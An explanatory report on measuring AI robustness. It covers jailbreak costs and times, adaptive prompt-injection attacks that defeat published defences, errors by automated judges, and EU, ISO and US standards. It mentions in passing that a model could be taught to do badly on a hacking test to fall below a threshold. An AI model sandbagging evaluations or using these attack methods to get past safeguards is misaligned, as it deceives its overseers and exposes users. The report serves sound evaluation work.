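| A freely downloadable model against a well-defended hosted one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Its attack times suggest that a single figure for a whole model can be badly misleading, because the same model may take 10 minutes to break on one subject and five hours on another. However, each row compares only two cases, so the ratios are illustrations rather than averages.

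More capable models were not much harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their average attack success rates in its public contest with Gray Swan. The squared correlation, R², was 0.097, so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in those rates. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will take more work to attack, although the institute measured success rates here rather than expert hours.

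In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, calls time a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that the experts keep improving. Davies says the team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. If so, the 40-fold increase may understate how much the safeguards improved, because the team that spent seven hours on the newer model had more experience than the team that broke the older one in 10 minutes. Timing today's experts on both models would help, if the older one were still available with its original safeguards.

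Inexperienced attackers would take longer, and the institute expects the difference to be large. FAR.AI's results also show how much skill matters. On Grok, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. On Gemini the shares were 2% and 46%. An attacker with that person's experience would need one or two tries, while the random search used for the headline prices needs dozens.

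Testers could partly account for differences in skill by timing several experts and including those who fail. Suppose three experts break a model after 4, 9 and 15 hours, while two others give up after 20 hours each. The three who succeeded took about 9 hours on average. Dividing the 68 hours spent by all five by the three successes gives about 23 hours, a fairer estimate of the time needed if the chance of success per hour is roughly constant.

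### Why the price changes

The price of breaking a cipher falls as computers get cheaper. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key for DES, a standard US cipher, in less than three days. People had expected this for years. The effort needed to jailbreak a model can drop sharply within hours once somebody publishes a technique, because other attackers only have to copy it. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes for the older model in its comparison because they used a publicly known attack. That time includes finding and applying the attack, but not inventing it.

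Automation can also lower the price by replacing expert hours with computing time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left such adaptive methods out of its test because they cost much more to run across many attacks and models. It acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, against which fixed attacks tend to fail. The leaderboard therefore omits the attacks most likely to matter for the two best-performing models.

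The first successful attack also costs far more than later ones. A burglar who has spent 15 minutes drilling into one safe must start again on another, but a universal jailbreak works on many requests with little extra effort. If finding one costs $14,200 and a criminal group uses it for 1,000 requests, the search costs only $14.20 per request. The developer can raise attackers' costs again by blocking the technique, so their total cost depends on how quickly it does so. Neither FAR.AI's prices nor the institute's times account for how quickly the developer responds.

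### What it means when a system holds

If every attack in a test fails, testers have only a lower bound on the cost of breaking the system. FAR.AI calculates its bound with the 3/*n* rule. Under this rule, if 1,000 attempts in a row fail, probably fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations in the pool work. An attacker drawing from the pool should then expect to try at least about 330 combinations before finding one that works.

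FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but that figure is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If the true average were exactly $14,200 and each try had the same chance of success, about one attacker in ten would succeed by the time they had spent $1,420.

The bound also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had tried ten times as many combinations and found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher, although the models would have been no safer. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same bound, but that isn't evidence that they are equally hard to break.

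Such a bound applies only to attackers who draw fixed combinations from FAR.AI's pool. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, resisted FAR.AI's attacks in the week of 13 July, but on 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got it to help with cyber-attacks. They don't give the jailbreak's cost or say when it was found, so it may predate FAR.AI's test. Whenever it was found, it doesn't contradict the bound, because somebody using a different method could have spent $100 or $1 million.

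Earlier evidence suggested that other methods worked. According to the security vendor Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's account, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack, and OpenAI fixed the attacks they reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed dollar an hour, that search would have cost about 50 times FAR.AI's bound.

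The UK institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. GPT-5.5 later resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks. The updates may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may have been weaker than the institute's.

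A bound in dollars can be meaningless if the attacker doesn't pay for the attempts. The software developer Simon Willison describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to make an AI assistant leak a secret by sending it e-mail. All 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant's owner paid the $500 bill for running the model, while the attackers spent only their time writing messages. Hours would be a better unit here, but a result in hours is hard to compare with FAR.AI's prices.

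A bound also applies only to the version of a system that was tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August and kept the July version in its coding tool, Codex. Both versions had the same name, but FAR.AI had tested only the July one.

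## Why can two measured attack rates often not be compared?

Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate the same quantity and both estimates are valid. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons fail one or both conditions. When a comparison fails either condition, a higher rate is poor evidence that one model is less safe or one attack is stronger.

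Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack rates to survival rates in drug trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three. Enrolling more patients would not show which drug is better, because the two percentages measure survival over different periods. They call the condition that this comparison fails "conceptual coherence". Their other condition, "measurement validity", would fail if, for example, the trial's records listed some dead patients as alive.

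Attack success rates can measure different things, depending on what counts as success, which harmful goals the test requests represent, what the attacker knows and may do, and how testers combine several attempts at the same goal. Huang and others reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while GCG collected one. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 independent tries would be about 98%.

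Extra tries may explain much of the apparent strength of other jailbreaks too. In a study by Chu and others, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88% of requests against a small Llama 2 model, with about 50 tries per request. The unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time, but with only one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times, with the model's randomness set high, and 83% of the requests succeeded. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, but the jailbreak's advantage looks much smaller when the unaltered requests also get 50 tries.

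Running the same test on two systems does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained its new model on the test's questions, the test doesn't measure the same thing on that model as on the old one. A fair comparison can also require different tests, as with toxic speech in English and French, where each language needs its own material. A tester who only wants to show that a jailbreak exists doesn't need a comparable rate.

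### The attacker

A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. In research on image classifiers, adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of a specific defence, repeatedly defeated published defences that had stopped the standard attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that defences which obscure a network's gradients give a false sense of security, and Tramèr and others broke more published defences in 2020.

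Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem with language models. They retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences variously add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter what the model reads or writes, or rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved more than 90% against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

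For the prompt-injection defences in the table, an automated attacker tried a text on the defended system and revised it based on the response, using up to 800 queries per case. The fixed attack was a single template included with AgentDojo, the test environment for agents.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
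|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A researcher who used that attack and that model could therefore report a 0% attack success rate for a defence that did nothing.

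The fixed and adaptive rates also measure different quantities by the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, because one comes from a single template and the other from the best of up to 800 queries. The rise from 28% to 99% therefore doesn't show how much anyone had overrated Spotlighting, though it does show that an attacker who adapts will usually get through. Half of the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting needed 14 queries or fewer, so the large query budget wasn't the main reason the attacks succeeded.

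Nasr and colleagues want anyone who proposes a defence to try hard to break it, using both human and automated attackers, and to make it easy for others to try. This would make claims about defences more believable, but it wouldn't make the rates comparable, because there is no standard adaptive attack. Two teams could both test the same defence adaptively and get very different rates. On 29 cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in a public contest together succeeded in all 29. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to compare defences.

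Their contest also produced some rates that can't be taken at face value. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, but 23.8% succeeded when it was protected by a filter called PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. As in Gray Swan's contests, variations of a successful attack can inflate the rate, and this contest encouraged such variations by giving more points for shorter texts.

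### The judge

Whoever or whatever decides that an attack succeeded will sometimes be wrong. Let *p* be the true success rate. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes it recognises, and *c* its specificity, the share of failures it correctly rejects. The rate the tester observes will be, on average,

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If *p* is 2% and *s* is 0.9, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 reports 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of those reported successes are false. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 reports 2.8%. One system could therefore look more than twice as susceptible as another just because the judge wrongly counted a few more of its failures as successes.

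A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce different measured attack rates when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each system and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge misses more successes on the first system (*s* = 0.76, *c* = 0.84) and raises more false alarms on the second (*s* = 0.90, *c* = 0.70).

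The errors of real judges can be much larger. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two judges with the majority vote of three experts. The language model GPT-4 missed 13.2% of the successes and counted 4.8% of the failures as successes. A keyword rule, which typically counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, missed the same share of successes but wrongly counted 53.2% of the failures. If the true success rate were 2%, the measured rate would be about 6% with GPT-4 and about 54% with the keyword rule.

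Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how a keyword rule can give a misleading success rate. They tested jailbreaks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when scored by the keyword rule and 2.7% when scored by a language model with detailed instructions. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 contained neither a refusal nor any help, only the request translated back into English.

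Language models used as judges can also disagree widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with people's labels for the same 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's flagged answers that really are harmful. The last column follows from Gao's figures, which imply that people considered about 45% of the answers harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Success rate it would report |
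|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models would probably do better. But a reader who sees only "an AI judge scored the answers" can't tell which row applies.

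Judges may do worse still on the unusual text that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four models under several attacks. On a selection that was half harmful and half harmless, four published judges did little better than chance. This result overstates how bad the judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The paper's counts of harmful and harmless answers also contradict its percentages, so it doesn't give a reliable overall false-alarm rate. It still shows that agreement among a panel of judges is no substitute for human labels, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

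Some researchers choose a judge that produces few false positives. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends this as the conservative choice, after finding that one common judge had a false-positive rate of 23% and another missed 74% of jailbreaks. This choice guards against overstating an attack's strength, but missed successes are the more dangerous error when someone claims that a model is safe.

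Gao and Schwinn's team both propose multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed successes. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed, so testers can't safely reuse a value from one test in another. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless answers. If the true success rate were 2%, the reported rate would be about 17.6%, and multiplying by a precision of 0.835 would lower it only to 14.7%.

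A better correction solves the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

This correction works if the tester knows *s* and *c* accurately for the particular system and attack, but small errors matter a lot when the true rate is low. With an observed rate of 6.7% and a sensitivity of 0.9, the corrected rate is 0.8% if specificity is 0.94 and 3.1% if it is 0.96. Measuring a specificity of about 0.95 to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless answers labelled by people, and a tester who compares several systems and attacks may need that many for each combination.

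Subtracting a baseline avoids part of the problem. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent each harmful request to eight freely downloadable systems, both unaltered and disguised by jailbreaks. On average, 11.08% of answers were unsafe without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one. If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, the false alarms cancel:

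*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*s* + *c* − 1)

If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the attack, the measured gap is smaller than the true one but has the right sign. That assumption is doubtful, because jailbreaks change the style of the answers. Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Judge error is another possibility, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

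### The model or the product

Testers may attack a bare model or a product that adds filters, tools and a system prompt. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time on one bare model and 10% of the time on a rival. The first model is sold with a filter that blocks nine tenths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the rival is sold without one. The first model then has a higher attack success rate than its rival when testers attack the bare models, but a lower rate, 4% against 10%, when they attack the products.

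*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks on systems that filter both input and output. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, so the researchers suggest that tests of models without filters may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice. But a product doesn't run every available filter, and an attacker who knows about a filter can try to evade it. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters against prompt injections only, and their adaptive attack succeeded 71% to 94% of the time when the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

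The same defence can also perform differently on different models. With Model Armor, the adaptive attack succeeded 90% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, which was already more resistant without it. PIGuard did better than Model Armor on both models, but comparing PIGuard's 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Model Armor's 56% on GPT-5 Mini would make Model Armor look like the stronger filter. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

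Hosted products can change during testing. Schwinn's team left out commercial models partly because developers often update or withdraw them without notice, and partly because harmful test requests led to account suspensions. A model's name may also not identify which model or version answered. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had two versions, and an older model handled some of Fable 5.1's requests.

It would help to report the exact version, dates, settings and every added safeguard, and to test both the bare model and the product where possible. Outsiders often can't do this, because developers may keep system prompts and filters secret. They can, however, repeat a small set of old attacks at the start and end of a test. If the success rate changes by more than chance would explain, the product has probably changed, but even if the rate stays the same, the developer may have changed something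 that doesn't affect those attacks.

### The test set

A test's overall attack success rate depends on its mix of tasks and on whether its requests are really harmful. A high rate on harmless or borderline requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Chu and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded most often in the political activities category, at rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless, including one that asked whether the model could generate policy proposals for a candidate. Another category, adult content, included a request for tips on using dating apps.

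Even when the requests are truly harmful, a higher rate for fraud than for weapons may only mean that the fraud requests were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues know of no principled way to make categories equally difficult. They consider the comparison reasonable if the requests represent what real users ask, because the rates then describe how often the system fails in actual use.

Testers can reduce the effect of the mix of categories by reporting a rate for each one. Readers can then recalculate two overall rates with the same weights, though any choice of weights reflects someone's priorities.

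A model that has trained on public test items may refuse those exact requests but answer slightly different ones. MLCommons, like Gray Swan, keeps its jailbreak prompts private, both for this reason and to avoid helping attackers. But secrecy makes flaws in the test prompts harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that the political requests were mostly unsuitable only because Chu and others had published them. MLCommons's compromise is to let authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the material under controlled conditions.

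Many tests are also too small for the comparisons people make with them. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests per model, and the MLCommons benchmark has 24 for each type of harm. If attacks succeed on 10 of 50 requests against one system and 15 of 50 against another, the difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 27 points. The second system could still be safer. A tester needs about 3,800 independent trials on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 3%.

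Testing both systems with the same requests usually reduces the number of requests needed, because the tester can concentrate on those where the results differ. Any comparison should include confidence intervals, but these account only for sampling error. If the attacker is weak and the judge is inaccurate, a test with a million requests would produce a very narrow interval around the wrong attack rate.

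### How far rankings move

Testers sometimes accept that measured attack rates are unreliable but hope that they still rank the systems correctly. Recent work suggests that this is reasonable when the rates are far apart but risky when they are close.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored 13 freely downloadable models' answers to the requests in five popular safety benchmarks, using every benchmark's judging procedure on each set of requests. For the requests in the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own judge rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four judges rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the judge generally affected the results more than changing the requests did, but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

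The rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions judge because it flagged nearly everything. Under every remaining combination, Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest models, and two models with their safeguards removed were among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, and one adapted for finance shifted by nine places. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate.

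Rewording the judge's instructions alone can change how models rank on safety. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested 12 versions of the instructions on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping the definition of harm the same. Depending on the version, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe of the six models and MiniMax M2 the safest or nearly so, but the order of several models between them changed with the wording. Zhang had no human labels and so couldn't determine which wording was best.

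Most of that variation came from copyright, where the rate moved by up to 39.6 points and it is often debatable whether an answer is harmful. For cybercrime, the rate moved by at most 3.5 points. Wording is therefore less of a concern when testing whether a model helps with hacking than the headline figure suggests, at least with this judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small language models. The models' rankings changed substantially with the treatment of "ambiguous" verdicts on benchmarks that produced many of them, but stayed fairly stable on one that produced few.

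Changing the attack budget can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that rewrites requests with one that wraps them in a layered story, testing both against the model Vicuna. Rewriting led by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the story method got one. When both could collect at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

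### What a report must state

The list below combines recommendations by Chouldechova, Nguyen, Gao and their colleagues with factors that the other studies found to matter. A reader needs every item to judge whether two rates are comparable.

- **Success:** the exact rule for what counts as a successful attack, including how the tester treated partial or ambiguous answers.
- **Unit and attempts:** whether the rate counts messages, conversations or goals, how many tries each goal got, and how the tester combined them.
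- **Attacker:** what the attacker knew, what access, time, money and computing power they had, and whether they adapted the attacks to this system's defences.
- **Judge:** the judge's version and full instructions, with its sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled answers from each system and attack in the comparison.
- **System:** the model's version, the test dates and settings, and any system prompt, tools, filters or substitute models.
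- **Test set:** where the requests came from, how many there were of each type, whether they were public before the model's training ended, and who checked that they were harmful.
- **Baseline:** the success rate of unaltered requests with the same number of tries and the same judge.
- **Usefulness:** how often the system completed harmless tasks with the same safeguards switched on.
- **Results:** the raw counts and confidence intervals for each type of request and attack, as well as the overall rate.

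## What are regulators and standards bodies doing to make the measures common?

The European Union requires some AI systems to resist attack, and several technical standards describe ways to test them, but neither the law nor the main standards set a pass mark. The US government has thresholds for testing the most advanced models, but it has classified those thresholds.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

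The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

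The article doesn't specify what level is appropriate. It requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with organisations such as measurement institutes. This duty mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. This is awkward because, in the Act, "robustness" mostly means coping with errors and faults, while adversarial examples are listed under cybersecurity. What researchers call robust accuracy is therefore mostly a cybersecurity measure under the Act. The Commission can still encourage benchmarks for it, since the duty also covers other relevant performance metrics.

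Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. A bank comparing two credit-scoring systems might not be able to tell from these figures which is harder to fool. One provider might report that 3% of attacks succeeded when applicants could falsify two answers on a form, and the other that 8% succeeded when they could falsify ten. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so the same firm can choose the measure, run the test and decide whether the result is good enough.

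These rules don't apply yet. The European Commission expected most high-risk rules to start in August 2026 or August 2027, but then proposed later dates for several requirements, including Article 15 (Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*). Under the final text, stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027 and those embedded in products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists the duties whose dates changed.

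The delay was partly because the European standards meant to fill in the details were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for them by April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. They planned separate standards for cybersecurity and for accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so providers will have a strong reason to use whatever tests the standards contain. But the bank's problem will remain if the standards let each provider choose its own threat model.

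The Act also affects who must test a system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an exemption for free and open-source systems. The exemption ends if someone puts them on the market as high-risk systems. A firm that builds a downloaded classifier into a loan product would have to show that the product resists attack, even though the classifier's developer probably knows more about its training data.

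### The code for general-purpose models

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including the leading language models, to attack their own models and document the results, using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't supply those protocols. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply.

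The code asks for evaluations that are scientifically rigorous and reproducible. It says testers should try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and should check whether someone could get around the model's safeguards. In many cases, developers should also bring in independent evaluators. These requirements are a reasonable response to the finding by Nasr and colleagues that many claims of near-zero attack rates relied on weak attacks.

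But each developer defines its own risk tiers and justifies its own rule for which risks to accept, so two companies could follow the code and still report results on different scales. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that US state and international rules also repeatedly require developers to write and update a safety framework. The rules are converging on which documents a company must produce, which is easier to agree on than what numbers should go in them.

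### What the technical standards set

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish joint standards under the name ISO/IEC. ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. Their main documents on attacks against AI differ in what they give a tester:

| Document | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | Vocabulary and an overview of methods |
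| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Mathematical proofs of robustness | A method |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Guidance on threats and responses |
| ETSI TS 104 050 | Types of threat to AI | Vocabulary |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Security testing of AI | An overview of methods |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI | Requirements, including a duty to test |

None of them sets a threshold for how well a system must resist attack. ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to a common measure. One property it covers is stability, which means that a network's answer stays the same throughout a region around an input, but the user chooses the region. One maker of a sign-reading network might prove stability for 90% of its test pictures when no pixel value changes by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and another for 40% when the limit is 8. Both would have followed the method, but comparing the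 two percentages would not show which network is more robust.

ETSI EN 304 223 has 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. It requires developers to test models and systems for security before release and recommends independent testers. A developer could claim to have met this requirement after trying a few old jailbreaks or after hiring experts for a month, so the claim is weak evidence of how susceptible a system is to attack.

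A standard for one kind of product could specify the alteration limit, the attack budget and the form of the report, and leave the pass mark to the product's buyers or regulators. There are good reasons not to put one permanent pass mark for all products in a general standard. A parcel sorter and a hospital need different levels of protection, and attacks change faster than standards bodies can revise a document. A fixed test may also become too easy, as the common robustness tests have for OpenAI's latest models.

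### NIST's tests and profiles

NIST, which publishes the taxonomy of attacks, also works on how to test for them. Its free software Dioptra lets people measure how much attacks and defences change a model's performance. In 2025 NIST published an outline of a general standard for testing and evaluating AI, and in January 2026 it drafted a guide to choosing and running automated benchmarks for language models and reporting the results. All of this work is about testing methods, and companies don't have to use it.

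A NIST "profile" applies a general set of security goals to a particular situation. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It can help a firm decide whether to work first on its AI mail assistant's permissions or logs, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant leaks data.

Congress may expand the federal government's role. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, is meant to improve how people track and process AI security and safety incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell's October principles for regulating AI include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

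Writing such a role into law is easier than making it work. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the main requirements of a proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. There is also no established body of certified assessors to carry them out. The institute expects this to take several years to build, so the order in which lawmakers impose the duties matters. A company that has to publish a comparable figure before there is an agreed way to measure it will have to invent its own method.

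### The White House framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline, but would not describe the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed AI companies the next day.

Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation* explains that companies can submit a model before release for up to 30 days of government review of its hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that developers would limit their own employees' access during the review and keep detailed logs of who used the model. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security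 risks, but defines neither term clearly. Several officials from different parts of the administration would carry out the review, which makes consistent judgements harder.

The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but withheld. Axios reported in September that the companies were relying largely on memory because officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

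The framework may not exclude freely downloadable models for long. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, WIRED reported on 12 August that the White House planned to include them once they reach frontier-level capabilities. The Center also notes that the government has tried more than once to restrict access to advanced models over national security concerns, so companies may not see the framework as wholly voluntary.

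These tests measure a model's ability to hack rather than its susceptibility to attack. A model that is excellent at hacking might be very hard to jailbreak, and a mediocre one might be easy. The results are still relevant to severity, because an attacker can gain more by jailbreaking a more capable model. But even if hacking scores were fully public, a buyer could not use them to judge how well the safeguards work.

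### The proposed hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, proposes a public scale instead. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the leading companies would then check that each model's safeguards match its level. The paper is unsigned and doesn't name a sponsor, so its political support is hard to judge.

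The paper takes as models the hazard categories that the Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories. The nuclear categories are less helpful because they depend heavily on how much of each radioactive material a building holds, which people can weigh or calculate, and AI has no equivalent quantity. Biosafety levels are a closer match because experts assign them by judging factors such as how easily a germ spreads and whether a treatment exists.

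A fixed hazard scale would avoid one problem with the Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft. A model that can do serious damage would not be given a lower level just because a rival's model can do the same. This would help a government track the total danger, though the agencies would have to revise the levels as defences improved.

Deciding whether safeguards are strong enough for a level is harder. The scale would need an attack budget for each level and rules for how skilled the testers must be and which judge they use, which the paper doesn't discuss. Six months looks very short for this work, especially as NIST already lacks the capacity to analyse every record in the National Vulnerability Database.

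### Sharing flaws in private

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has concentrated on sharing information among its members. Under an agreement, member companies can tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The Forum's *Publications* page dates the agreement to 28 March 2025 and lists a progress update from February 2026.

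This could do a lot of good when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, because a developer can warn its rivals without publishing the technique, though companies outside the Forum may get no warning. It does less for common measurement, because outsiders can't count the flaws that members exchange or see how quickly members fix them. If members used the jailbreak rating that Ferreira describes, they could at least attach a comparable severity to each report and publish yearly totals by severity without revealing any single flaw.

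### Can a secret test produce a public measure?

The best reason for secrecy is that a detailed test of hacking ability is useful to attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they could use it to evaluate or improve their own systems. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model on them, or teach it to do badly on them to fall below a threshold. And some tests may draw on intelligence about what foreign hackers can do, which the government could not publish without exposing its sources. Third Way, a think tank that wants mandatory vetting, accepts in *Check Before Launch* that agencies with classified information need to be consulted, but says evaluations should be as transparent as practicable.

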